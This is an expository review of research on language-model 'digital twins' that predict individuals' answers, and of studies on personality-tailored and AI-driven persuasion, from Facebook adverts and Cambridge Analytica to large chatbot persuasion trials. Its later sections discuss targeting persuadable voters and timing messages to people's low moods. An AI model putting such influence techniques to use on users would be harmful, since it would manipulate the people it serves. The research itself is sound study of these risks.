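A *digital twin* is a language model that is given one person's data and used to predict how that person would answer new questions. Its main appeal is that researchers don't have to choose in advance which trait or act to predict. The same twin can fill in a personality questionnaire and predict whether the person would accept a job in another city, even if they have never faced such a choice. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) calls every digital twin a lossy representation, because no set of inputs fully captures a person. Researchers disagree about how much is lost. Two groups each built twins of more than a thousand Americans and drew very different conclusions about how well the twins work.

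### Building and testing a twin

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, simulated each of 1,052 American adults, first with GPT-4o and, in the latest version of the study, with Claude Opus 5.5.

Each participant talked for about two hours with an AI voice interviewer. The script came from the American Voices Project, a study of life in the United States. Participants first told the story of their life, then answered questions on subjects such as work, health, politics, money and encounters with the police. A language model added about 80 follow-up questions per interview. If someone mentioned enjoying nature as a child in New Hampshire, it could ask which trails they had liked. The average participant spoke about 6,500 words.

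Participants then answered the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances, and a 44-item Big Five questionnaire. They also played five economic games for real money and took part in five psychological experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

To create a twin, the researchers put the interview transcript into a prompt, told the model to answer exactly as this person would, and included as many as four questions with their answer options. They did not train the model on the person's data. Other versions of the prompt replaced the transcript with the participant's survey answers, a short self-description, or five demographic facts (age, gender, race, political ideology and party), and one combined the transcript with the survey answers.

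To avoid testing the model on answers it had already been given, the researchers removed the questions they were asking from any prompt that included survey answers. For the Big Five, they removed every statement about the trait in question. They also dropped 27 GSS questions that the interview script more or less covered, such as whether the person was born in the United States, which left 150. Including those 27 would have raised the accuracy of the interview twins from 69.4% to 72.4%.

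### Accuracy on survey questions

The table shows how often each method picked the participant's exact answer. The last column, added for comparison, puts these results on a scale where 0% is the accuracy of picking the most common answer and 100% is the participants' own consistency over two weeks.

| Information used | Correct answers | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Commonest answer for everyone | 59.3% | 0% |
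| Participant's short self-description | 59.7% | 2% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 5% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 67% |
| Interview and survey answers, fine-tuned open model | 75.2% | 79% |
| Participant's own retest | 79.5% | 100% |

Giving the model demographics barely improved on guessing the most common answer, whereas giving it two hours of conversation closed half the gap. This is strong evidence that the model used information about the individual. A fine-tuned model, Qwen3.5-27B, did better still, but it was trained on other participants' answers to the same questions, which do not exist for a new question. The same model fine-tuned with demographics alone reached only 62.2%, so most of its success came from the interviews and surveys.

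The first version of the study reported that the interview twins were 85% as accurate as the participants' own retest, but giving everyone the most common answer would score about 75% on the same measure.

As with personality questionnaires, a twin's accuracy can exceed the person's own retest consistency. If someone answers "agree" to a question 80% of the time and "disagree" otherwise, their answers on two occasions will match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a twin that always predicts "agree" will be right 80% of the time. However, memory of the first answers may inflate retest consistency. For 108 of 131 questions, participants' consistency over two weeks was higher than the reliability that earlier researchers had estimated from people surveyed years apart.

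Park and colleagues also studied how the interviews helped. Claude Opus 5.5 read 200 participants' transcripts and judged whether each one contained the answers to the survey questions. The transcripts contained explicit answers to about 10% of the questions, and explicit or implied answers to 41%. For example, the model could infer that one participant had no supervisor at work because they had been on disability for about 17 years. Transcripts covered 70% of the questions about facts and behaviour but only 26% of those about political attitudes. Interviews therefore gave better results than survey answers on background and work, but worse results on gender, sexuality and family, where a person's other attitudes are a good guide.

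### How much of the interview the twin needs

Most of the gain required far less than two hours of material. The researchers randomly removed 80% of the questions and answers from each transcript, leaving roughly 1,300 of the participant's words. Accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%, and the twins kept 74% of their lead over twins built from demographics.

A 24-minute interview might not work as well, because a random fifth of a long interview still covers many subjects, and people may say more once they have been talking for an hour. But many people have probably told a chatbot more than 1,300 words about themselves.

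The researchers also replaced each transcript with a bullet-point summary, which removed most of the person's own phrasing. Accuracy was 68.7%, so the content of the answers mattered much more than their wording. Decision trees trained on embeddings of the transcripts reached 61.6%, no better than decision trees trained on demographics. But in the interview study by Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, embeddings worked and prompting failed. The results may differ because an embedding averages out details such as a disability, which determine the answers to many survey questions but matter less for a personality score.

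### Correlation within one person and across people

On the Big Five, twins built from demographics reached a correlation of 0.73 with the participants' scores, and twins built from interviews and surveys reached 0.86. The first figure is surprisingly high, since five demographic facts should reveal little about personality, and the twins' average error is a better guide. On a scale from 1 to 5, demographic twins were off by 0.65 points, the same error as giving everyone the sample's average scores. Twins built from interviews and surveys were off by 0.47, and when the participants retook the test, their answers differed from their first ones by 0.30.

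The appendix explains how a correlation of 0.73 can come with no reduction in error. Most studies of Likes and posts take one trait and correlate predicted and actual scores across people, which measures how well the model distinguishes, for example, more extraverted people from less extraverted ones. Park and colleagues instead correlated each person's five predicted trait scores with that person's five actual scores, then averaged the results over everyone. Their figure measures how well the model distinguishes a person's high traits from their low ones. Most people describe themselves as more agreeable than neurotic, so a twin can do well on this measure without any information about the individual.

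Suppose a twin gives the same five scores for two people, Grace and Hugo:

| | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism | Correlation with the twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twin's answer for both | 3.5 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2.5 | |
| Grace | 4 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 2 | 0.98 |
| Hugo | 3 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4 | 2.5 | 0.77 |

The twin seems to match both people closely, but it doesn't distinguish between them. It gives them the same extraversion rating, although Hugo is a full point more extraverted than Grace. The study also averages the correlations after a transformation that gives extra weight to high values, which raises this pair's average from 0.88 to 0.93.

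The appendix also reports a correlation across people of 0.56 for the interview twins, compared with 0.83 within people. The correlation across people is the usual measure and the one to compare with other methods. It is still higher than the uncorrected 0.45 for spouses in Connelly and Ones's meta-analysis, and much higher than the near-zero results from prompting in several earlier studies of interviews. Part of the reason is that these interviews were long and touched on personality directly. They stated or implied the answers to 53% of the questionnaire's statements, and to 84% of those about neuroticism, probably because the interviewer asked about stress, anxiety and depression.

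The two kinds of correlation differ even more for the economic games. In the dictator game, a participant received $5 and chose how much to give to another participant. The other games measured trust, reciprocity and willingness to cooperate. With each choice converted to a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 for demographic twins and 0.29 for twins built from interviews and surveys. Predicting the sample's average choice for everyone did about as well, with an error of 0.28. When participants played the games again, their choices differed from their original ones by an average of 0.21.

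Across games for the same person, the interview twins' choices correlated 0.48 with the participants' choices, largely because the model could tell which games draw larger sums. Across people within the same game, the correlation was 0.11. The participants' own choices two weeks apart correlated 0.44, so people differed in fairly stable ways that the twins mostly missed. The transcripts contained little evidence of these differences, since none stated how the person would play and Claude found a basis for inferring it in only about 5% of cases.

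### Nineteen studies with new questions

The second group worked with *Twin-2K-500*, a public dataset released by Olivier Toubia and colleagues in 2025. More than 2,000 Americans answered its 500 questions in four sessions that took about two and a half hours in total. More than half of the questions come from personality tests. The rest cover demographics, cognitive ability, economic preferences, classic experiments on biased judgement, and prices. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) describes the standard test on this dataset, which uses the 500 answers to predict 88 withheld ones.

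*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science Advances* in 2026) reports a harder test. The researchers invited the same people back for 19 new preregistered studies, and 1,784 people took part in at least one. The studies measured 164 outcomes on subjects such as hiring algorithms, privacy, luxury goods and sharing news. GPT-4.1 answered the same questions as each participant's twin, with the participant's 500 earlier answers in the prompt.

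They measured accuracy as 1 minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a fraction of the scale's length. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. They also calculated correlations across people for each outcome.

| Information used | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
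| No information about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic answers | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| All 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

An accuracy of 0.748 is less impressive than it sounds because even uninformed guesses can score high on this measure. If people's answers were spread evenly along a scale, a program that always chose the middle would score 0.75. Adding the 486 answers beyond demographics raised accuracy by 0.002, which was not statistically significant.

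Full twins improved the correlation more than the accuracy. By the median-split formula, a correlation of 0.20 would place about 56 people in 100 on the correct side of the median, compared with 55 for demographic twins. Peng and colleagues explain how the correlation can rise while accuracy stays the same. Suppose two people with similar demographics answer 2 and 4. Demographic twins might answer 3 for both, while full twins might answer 3 and 5. Every twin is off by one point, but the full twins rank the two people correctly.

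The correlations behind this average varied widely between outcomes. For a measure of how much people felt they lacked control, the correlation rose from 0.11 with demographics to 0.56 with all the answers. Correlations tended to be higher for outcomes related to personality and cognitive ability, and lower for politics and for questions where people want to give a respectable answer.

### Why the two studies disagree

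The two studies used different language models, but this explains little of the disagreement. When Park and colleagues switched from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 5.5, accuracy on the survey rose by about four points for every kind of twin, including those built from demographics, so the richest twins' lead over the demographic ones hardly changed, going from 12.1 to 12.4 points. Peng and colleagues also tried newer models than GPT-4.1, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but their best correlation, 0.23, came from GPT-4.1 with its randomness set to zero.

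Part of the gap between 0.83 for personality and 0.20 for the new studies arises because the first is a correlation within people and the second is a correlation across people. But the twins built from interviews and surveys still reached 0.64 across people on survey questions with ordered answers. That figure is a *latent* correlation, which estimates what the correlation would be if people had answered on a continuous scale. Latent correlations are usually higher than ordinary ones, but this is unlikely to account for the gap between 0.20 and 0.64.

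The choice of baseline affects how good a result looks. The first test of Twin-2K-500 reported 72% accuracy, or 88% of the participants' own consistency, which seemed encouraging, but it didn't compare the twins with demographics. The 19 new studies found slightly higher accuracy, about 75%, which seemed disappointing because demographics did just as well. Baselines can't explain all the differences between results, though, since rich data beat demographics by 12 points in one study and by almost nothing in the other.

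The most important difference is probably in the questions. The American Voices interview and the GSS both cover politics, religion, family and work. For twins built from survey answers, the prompt could include answers to even more closely related questions, such as the person's view of sex between teenagers when the question was whether sex before marriage is wrong. The 19 new studies covered matters such as algorithmic hiring, on which personality and reasoning tests give only indirect evidence.

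Two further results support this explanation. First, the twins that did well on the GSS did badly on the economic games, even though the people, model and transcripts were the same. Their correlation across people on the games was 0.11, even lower than the average in the new studies. Second, Peng and colleagues tested how much the 500 answers could reveal by training a separate decision-tree model for each outcome on the actual answers of up to 650 participants. The correlation stayed below 0.29. The twins, without seeing anyone's answers to the new questions, did about as well as such a model trained on 180 people. So the twins captured a good part of the little information the data contained about those questions.

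A model may also do better on familiar questions because its training data covers them. In the new studies, twins reproduced the *default effect*, people's tendency to stay with whatever option applies if they do nothing, in a well-known version of the experiment but not in a new one. A twin's success on a famous experiment could therefore come from the published literature rather than from information about the person.

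The best way to test a simulation of a particular person is to ask it questions like those it will be used to answer. A simulation that predicts someone's view of abortion from a long interview about their life and politics may be useless for predicting whether they will buy a handbag.

### Compressed variation and stereotypes

Peng and colleagues identified five ways their twins distorted human behaviour: the twins varied too little, leaned on demographic stereotypes, represented some groups better than others, had ideological leanings of their own, and behaved too rationally. The researchers looked for these patterns after seeing the data. Park and colleagues then tested their own twins for the same problems and for others from earlier research. The table gives some of their results.

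| Measure | Demographic twins | Interview and survey twins | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers, relative to participants | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Average correlation between pairs of survey questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Average correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Size of experimental effects, relative to participants | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |

Interviews and surveys closed about half of the gap between demographic twins and real people on seven of the study's eight measures, but none of the distortions disappeared.

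Some compression is unavoidable, since even good predictions stay close to the average when the evidence is weak. Decision trees trained on the participants' survey answers had a spread of 0.85, about the same as the best twins' 0.87. The twins' spread is therefore not a flaw when someone uses a twin to predict one person, but it is when someone treats a thousand twins as a thousand survey respondents.

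The extra consistency between attitudes is more worrying for individuals. Real people hold mixtures of views that party labels don't predict, such as a Republican who supports abortion rights. Twins make these views more consistent than they are. On Peng and colleagues' new questions, the twins' answers were closer to those of demographic twins than to the person's own, with average distances of 0.13 and 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

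The most detailed twins in the other study did better, giving the same answer as the person 73% of the time and the same answer as the demographic twin 69% of the time. When they departed from the demographic answer, they matched the person 64% of the time. But twins built from a short self-description stereotyped heavily, matching the demographic twin 75% of the time and the person only 60%. A paragraph about enjoying sports and family seems to give the model little information beyond the type of person who might have written it.

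Accuracy also differs between groups. In the 19 new studies, twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. In the GSS test, interviews and surveys reduced the gap between the best- and worst-predicted education groups from 6.9 to 2.7 points. Participants' own consistency differed by 3.5 points, so some people are harder to predict partly because their answers change more.

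In the five experiments, the twins usually reacted in the right direction but far too strongly, which matters to anyone who plans to test a message or policy on twins first. A researcher who used interview twins to choose a sample size would recruit between 3 and 20 people per group for four of the experiments, where detecting the real effects requires between 21 and 145. Fine-tuning on other participants' responses to the same experiments brought the typical effect down to the right size, but that requires running the experiment on people first.

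### Hyper-rationality

*Hyper-rationality* is the tendency of twins to be better informed or more calculating than the people they imitate. In the 19 new studies, twins tended to answer factual questions perfectly, such as those about fees and surcharges, while the people they imitated made mistakes. The twins also showed stronger intuitions about numbers. Telling the model how the person had scored on 85 cognitive ability questions did not stop this.

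Interviews and surveys did not reduce hyper-rationality in the economic games either. Park and colleagues found that the twins' average choices were closer than the participants' to the choice that earns the player the most money, by 0.042 for demographic twins and 0.043 for twins built from interviews and surveys. When the participants were retested, their average choices were 0.013 closer than in the first test.

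The name only partly fits the twins' choices in the games. In the public goods game, players decide how much of $4 to put into a common pot, and keeping everything earns the most. Participants contributed 74% and the richest twins 56%, the more selfish choice. But in the trust game, sending all the money earned the most because of how much the receivers returned, and participants sent 68% while the twins sent only 52%. In the prisoner's dilemma, where betraying one's partner always earns more, demographic twins cooperated 98% of the time and participants 64%.

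A simpler explanation is that the twins stay close to the model's default behaviour. Without any information about a person, Claude sent half the money, contributed half and always cooperated. Adding interviews and surveys changed its behaviour in the prisoner's dilemma, where the twins built from the most data cooperated 70% of the time, but hardly changed it in the other two games. The language models that predicted students' cooperation with chatbots were similarly insensitive to the situation.

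### Commercial interests and later studies

Three members of the first group, Joon Sung Park, Percy Liang and Michael Bernstein, co-founded Simile, a company that develops AI simulations of human behaviour, and Robb Willer holds shares in it. Peng and colleagues note that Simile recently raised $100 million. Another member of the first group, Jonne Kamphorst, co-founded a company that simulates populations. The group designed its study, collected the data and ran the first analyses before either company existed, but revised the study afterwards. It registered its main tests in advance, but not its tests of combined interviews and surveys, the fine-tuned model or the distortions.

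These interests are a reason to want independent checks, but the study is open about its weaknesses. Its abstract reports the failure on the economic games, and it gives baselines that make its headline figures look smaller. Outsiders can obtain the survey answers and the twins' responses for academic research. They can't obtain the interviews, which contain life stories that would be hard to make anonymous, so they can't rebuild the interview twins from the original transcripts. Anyone can rebuild the twins used in the 19 new studies, because that group published its data and code.

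*Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026), subtitled "Why Richer Personas Fail to Deliver Individual Fidelity in LLMs as Human Surrogates", addresses the same dispute. The claim in its subtitle fits the results from the 19 new studies better than those from the GSS. Di Cursi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about most of the twins they built from Facebook posts.

*From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* tries to improve the method by learning a short description of the person for each kind of task, rather than putting all 500 answers into the prompt. It also learns rules for when an answer should influence a prediction and in which direction. These rules would at least let a researcher check whether a prediction about someone's spending came from their attitude to money or from their age.

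Collecting the data for a twin costs more than running it, since both groups relied on volunteers who sat through hours of questions. At list prices, it cost about 72 cents to have one interview twin answer 244 questions, while participants received $30 for the second round of surveys. *Synthetic Personalities* points out that published work lacks twins built from records that companies already have, such as market research panels and loyalty programmes. A company could build these without interviewing anyone, but how well they worked would depend on what the records cover. Park and colleagues say the same of their own method: an interview about fashion would not be worth its cost if the task concerned exercise.

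## What knowledge of a person's traits adds to an AI system's influence

An advertiser or chatbot that gives everyone the same message may persuade many people without knowing anything about them. Trait inference adds only the extra persuasion that comes from personal knowledge, so a fair trial compares a tailored message with a good general one. Several of the best-known trials compared tailored messages with something easier to beat.

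### From a trait estimate to a gain in influence

Tailoring a message to a person's trait helps the sender only if the estimate of the trait is correct, the message suits people with that trait, and it works better than the best general message. Estimates from digital footprints are often wrong, and a copywriter or language model may misjudge what appeals to introverts. Even a message that suits introverts may persuade them less than a plain list of a product's advantages.

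Suppose a company has one advert for extraverts and one for introverts. Compared with its general advert, the right one adds *b* to a person's response and the wrong one subtracts *b*. If the company guesses the type correctly with probability *p*, its average gain is

p × b − (1 − p) × b = (2p − 1) × b

With a correlation of 0.40 between estimated and actual extraversion, the median-split formula gives a *p* of about 63%. The gain is 0.26*b*, about a quarter of what perfect knowledge would bring. If perfectly matched adverts raised sales by 20%, this company's sales would rise by about 5%.

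The formula somewhat underestimates the company's gain because it treats slight and extreme introverts alike. The advantage of the right advert may grow with a person's distance from the average. Mistakes then matter less, since most involve people near the average, for whom the choice of advert makes little difference. If traits and estimates are also normally distributed, the company gets exactly *r* times the gain from perfect knowledge, or 40% at r = 0.40.

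| Correlation of estimate with trait | Correct guesses | Share of the full gain, same stakes for everyone | Share of the full gain, higher stakes for extreme people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 56% | 13% | 20% |
| 0.40 | 63% | 26% | 40% |
| 0.56 | 69% | 38% | 56% |

Wrong guesses do seem to make messages less persuasive. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) tested donation appeals aimed at demographic groups. Appeals aimed at the wrong group consistently did worse than generic ones, while appeals aimed at the right group beat generic ones in only one of two studies. If a wrong message loses twice as much as a right one gains, the sender has to guess correctly more than two-thirds of the time to benefit, so 63% accuracy is not enough.

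### Personality-matched adverts on Facebook

The early evidence came from questionnaires. In a 2012 experiment by Hirsh, Kang and Bodenhausen, people reported more positive attitudes to a mobile phone and a stronger intention to buy it when the advert suited their personality. Matz, Kosinski and colleagues tested whether matching also changes what people do, using three advertising campaigns that reached more than 3.5 million people (*Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, 2017).

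Facebook let advertisers select fans of particular pages, but not users by personality. The researchers used the myPersonality data to pick pages with unusually extraverted fans, such as "Making People Laugh", and pages with unusually introverted fans, such as "Stargate". Designers then made adverts for each type. One campaign sold beauty products to British women aged 18 to 40. Another promoted a crossword app in the United States, with adverts for people high or low in openness. The table shows purchases or installations per 100,000 people reached.

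| Campaign and audience | Advert made for this audience | Advert made for the opposite type |
|---|---|---|
| Beauty products, introverts | 15.9 | 8.1 |
| Beauty products, extraverts | 14.4 | 11.4 |
| Crossword app, low openness | 956 | 415 |
| Crossword app, high openness | 478 | 537 |

Adverts that matched people's personalities sold 54% more beauty products than mismatched ones and led to 31% more installations of an app. But a company without personality data would show everyone whichever advert worked better overall, so these figures overstate what the data adds.

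For beauty products, the better single advert was the introverted one, which sold 13.6 per 100,000 across both audiences, compared with 15.1 for matched adverts. With this baseline, tailoring raised sales by 11%. The whole gain came from extraverts, and a difference as large as theirs would arise by chance about one time in ten. For the crossword app, the low-openness advert did better with both audiences, so tailoring gained nothing. Choosing the better advert after the results are in slightly favours the single advert, but a company could find the better one with a small trial.

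The 54% also seems too large to come from extraversion alone. Fans of the extraverted pages were on average 0.54 standard deviations above the mean in extraversion, and fans of the introverted pages were 0.20 below it. If scores were normally distributed, about 64% of the women were on the side of the mean that their Like suggested. With sorting this rough, the gain formula gives a 54% gap only if a correctly matched advert sold about seven times as well as a mismatched one. More likely, the Likes also reflected tastes that affected how women responded to the adverts. These tastes probably lie outside the Big Five, because the researchers had chosen pages whose fans were close to average on the other four traits.

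The third campaign, which promoted a puzzle game to fans of similar games, did include a standard advert. These fans were somewhat introverted on average, and an advert written for introverts ("Phew! Hard day?") led to about 15% more installations than the company's usual one. The researchers give further evidence that the introvert advert wasn't simply better for everybody. Still, they needed to know only the average personality of the audience, and nothing about any individual.

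Eckles and colleagues objected in 2018 that Facebook's algorithms show adverts to users predicted to respond, rather than to a random part of the chosen audience, so two adverts aimed at the same audience can reach different people. In *Reply to Eckles et al*, Matz and colleagues accepted that this can threaten the validity of field studies but argued that it was unlikely to explain their results. Their argument is reasonable for the beauty campaign, since the algorithm would have had to find keener buyers for the matching advert in both audiences. The crossword campaign is harder to defend because the number of people reached ranged from 8,926 to 29,277 across the four combinations of advert and audience. The platforms' own testing tools don't solve the problem because, according to *The A-B Test Deception*, they too can deliver each advert to its own optimised mix of users.

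### What Cambridge Analytica could do

Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, made this kind of targeting notorious. The ICO (2020), Britain's data protection regulator, reviewed 700 terabytes of data and more than 300,000 documents to find out what the company had done.

Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at the University of Cambridge, built a Facebook quiz app with about 300,000 users. It also collected data on their friends, up to 87 million people in all by Facebook's estimate. Kogan used quiz answers and Likes to model the personalities of the users and their friends, and his company sold the data, or scores derived from it, to Cambridge Analytica's parent company. The sale eventually covered about 30 million American voters. Cambridge Analytica combined the scores with voter files and consumer data, then grouped similar people as possible advertising targets. Some of the Likes it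 used to score partisanship, such as "Re-elect President Obama in 2012", required little inference.

The regulator found that the company mostly used standard, freely available software. Its models had some success with the people whose data they were trained on, but their accuracy on new people was "likely much lower". In internal messages, staff doubted the predictions and worried about the gap between the company's public claims and its work. The company's claim to hold 5,000 data points on each of 230 million Americans appeared to be exaggerated.

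The investigators could not determine whether any part of a campaign used Kogan's data, although they suspected that some of it informed advertising in the 2016 presidential election. They found no sign that the company worked on Britain's referendum on leaving the European Union, beyond some early enquiries. The investigation showed that the company had no special ability to infer voters' traits. The company's predictions were less accurate than those of the published models, so it would have achieved only a small part of whatever gain perfect matching offers. The investigation concerned data protection and did not measure votes, so it can't show that the adverts had no effect.

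### Messages written by language models

Professional designers made the adverts for the Facebook campaigns, which limited how many versions were affordable. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) instead used ChatGPT and its predecessor GPT-3 to write personalized messages, in four studies with 1,788 participants. In most of these studies, people judged messages written for different personality types. Among 471 people, for example, those one standard deviation higher in extraversion rated the extraverted iPhone advert 0.29 standard deviations higher relative to the introverted one. The difference for agreeableness was zero. As in the Facebook campaigns, such results can't show that matching beats a good general advert.

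The last study did compare tailored adverts with generic ones. The researchers already had questionnaire scores for 297 people, and ChatGPT wrote each of them an advert based on their most unusual trait. People who first saw a tailored advert for a weekend in Rome were willing to pay $117 more than people who first saw a generic one, on a scale up to $2,000. When everyone had rated both adverts, the gap was $58. For Nike trainers, the tailored advert added about $5 in the first comparison and $2 in the second, neither statistically significant.

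These amounts are what people said they would pay, and the traits came from a questionnaire. If the advertiser had estimated the traits from Likes with a correlation of 0.40, the $117 would fall to between $31 and $47, depending on the version of the gain formula. The tailored adverts may also have had the advantage of being longer. In the examples that Matz and colleagues print, the generic Rome advert has about 70 words and the tailored ones have between 94 and 121. Testing an advert tailored to the wrong trait would have helped to separate the effect of matching from the effect of a longer, livelier text.

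Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) studied 8,587 Americans in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*. A control group read nothing, and everyone else read a 200-word political message that GPT-4 wrote for them. GPT-4 received between one and nine true facts about some participants, such as their age, religion and party, and false facts or none about others. On average over four issues, messages based on true facts moved opinion by 4.83 percentage points, messages based on false facts by 3.12, and untargeted messages by 6.20.

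The differences between the true-facts condition and the other two could be due to chance. But the estimates show no sign that personal knowledge helped, even though participants had supplied the facts, so the model didn't have to infer them. Giving GPT-4 nine facts instead of one made no detectable difference either. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may have represented each group's beliefs crudely, which would make its tailoring stereotyped or off-putting.

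The psychologists Teeny and Matz cautioned against reading this as proof that AI can't improve personalised persuasion. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, saying that later models or other methods might do better. Personality could also work differently from the demographic and political facts their study used. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, 440 people rated real political adverts from Facebook, and 804 more did so in a repeat study. People found an advert more persuasive the more closely its appeal to openness matched their own openness.

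However, someone can find an advert persuasive without changing their mind. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments in which a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality changed how much people trusted it but did not consistently change how much they gave to charity. Matz and colleagues likewise found stronger effects on ratings of adverts than on willingness to pay.

Telling people that adverts are tailored seems to give them little protection. In the iPhone study, people who had learned that an AI wrote the adverts to suit different personalities still preferred the ones that matched their own. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* reports a similar result for political adverts introduced by a pop-up warning.

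### Personal knowledge in conversation

A chatbot can use what it knows about a person in every reply, so personal knowledge might be more useful in conversation. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate social and political questions online for about ten minutes, each against another person or GPT-4. In half the debates, the opponent received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition before and after the debate.

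People who debated GPT-4 when it had the six facts had 81% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterward than people who debated a human without the facts. When GPT-4 with the facts and the human were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64% of the time. Without the facts, GPT-4 raised the odds by only 22%, which could be chance. Humans who received the facts did slightly worse than those who didn't, though that could also be chance.

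The 81% combines the effect of GPT-4 with the effect of the facts. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the facts isolates their effect. The original article reported a significant difference (P = 0.04), but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, found that this result came from a calculation error. The facts raised the odds by an estimated 49%, with a plausible range from a 3% reduction to a 128% increase (P = 0.07). By the conversion that gave 64%, GPT-4 with the facts would beat GPT-4 without them about 60% of the time. The study was too small to tell whether the true effect is zero or quite large.

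A much larger study gives a precise answer, at least for politics. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models, which tried to bring them round to a given position. The researchers tried three ways of personalising the conversation:

- They put the participant's initial opinion, and the reasons the participant had given for it, into the prompt.
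- They fine-tuned models on earlier conversations that included such information along with nine demographic and political facts.
- They trained a separate model to use all this information to choose the most persuasive of several possible replies.

Personalisation increased opinion change by an average of 0.43 percentage points across the three methods, with a plausible range of 0.22 to 0.64. No single method added more than one point. The average conversation moved opinion by about 9.4 points, so personalisation accounted for roughly a twentieth of the effect. Instructing the model to argue with facts and evidence added 2.29 points over a plain instruction to persuade, and switching from an older to a newer version of GPT-4o added 3.5.

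The best explanation is that the models persuaded mainly by supplying a lot of information, and similar information persuades most people. Across the prompts, each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, although the most persuasive models and prompts also tended to make less accurate claims. Moral reframing, which adapts an argument to the listener's values, was less persuasive than the plain instruction.

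Smaller studies point the same way. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) describes experiments by Lin and colleagues in which personalisation first looked like the most effective strategy. That comparison was made after the fact, and the advantage did not hold up in a further experiment with a control group that received no personalised answers. A model may personalise more when a conversation is already going well, which would make personalisation look effective even if it had no effect.

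### Inferring compared with asking

A chatbot can also learn about a person by asking questions. In a study by Peters and colleagues, a chatbot that covertly questioned people estimated their personality about as well as a model trained on tens of thousands of people's Likes. People also tell chatbots things that trait scores don't include, such as why they hold a view and what would change their mind.

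This helps explain why prior knowledge added so little in the British study. The conversations averaged seven turns, so even a model that started with no information could soon respond to a participant's objections. The 0.43-point gain is therefore the effect of giving prior knowledge to a chatbot that can already learn from a participant's replies, and it may understate the value of knowing the person. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion 41% more than a 200-word message, and part of that difference may come from the model's ability to respond to what participants said.

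Inference from footprints is more useful when the system isn't in conversation with the person. It works on people who would never answer a question about themselves, and it doesn't always need data about them. Matz and colleagues point out that an advertiser who targets fans of a page associated with introversion learns something about everyone who follows the link, even though Facebook never reveals who saw the advert.

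Inferring traits can also help a sender choose whom to approach, which may matter more than choosing what to say. Suppose 5% of a million voters are undecided, and a message persuades one in ten undecided voters and nobody else. Sending it to 100,000 random voters would persuade 500 people. Suppose the sender instead used a model that identifies undecided voters with a modest AUC of 0.70. The 100,000 voters it ranked highest would include about 13,800 of the 50,000 undecided voters, if its scores follow normal curves. The same untailored message would then persuade about 1,380 people, almost three times as many.

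The ICO found that AggregateIQ, a Canadian company that placed adverts for the Vote Leave campaign, sorted voters by how persuadable they were and targeted them accordingly. In the British study, conversations moved people who initially disagreed by 15.2 points, compared with 9.4 for everybody, partly because they had further to move. Knowing who disagreed was therefore far more useful for choosing an audience than for adapting the argument. But disagreement is an opinion rather than a trait. Hackenburg and Margetts cite research suggesting that political messages affect people in broadly similar ways regardless of their demographic traits, in which case selecting an audience by those traits would bring little.

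The third possible use is timing. Matz and colleagues suggest that mood could mark a critical moment for persuasion, since people in a good mood judge products more favourably and think less systematically. Vulnerable moments may matter too. Suppose one day in ten is a low day for a person, and a message works twice as well on those days. A sender who always knew the low days could nearly double the message's effect by sending it only then. If phone sensors detected low days only as well as they detected people with symptoms in the national American sample (an AUC of 0.57), the gain would be about 4%. A chatbot would not need sensors if the user mentioned feeling low.

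### Could longer memory and cheaper tailoring change the result?

Most of these trials gave a model a few facts about each person and one short interaction with them. An assistant that remembers a year of conversations has far more information, and its user may trust it more. *Tailored to you* (2026), which compares assistants personalised by memory with those personalised by a survey, cites a study in which giving an AI access to earlier chats made people more likely to see it as a friend than as a tool. A friend's advice may carry extra weight even if the argument is no better adapted to the listener, and a trial with strangers can't measure this. *Personalized to Persuade* cites an argument for using traits and moral values because richer psychological profiles might work better than demographics.

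The cost of producing adverts also matters. In the beauty campaign, matched adverts brought about 15 more purchases per million people than the better single advert. Those sales would hardly pay for an extra set of professionally designed adverts, but they are worth having if a language model writes the adverts for almost nothing. A sender could also test messages on digital twins before choosing one, although the most detailed twins in Park and colleagues' study reacted to experiments about five times as strongly as the people they imitated.

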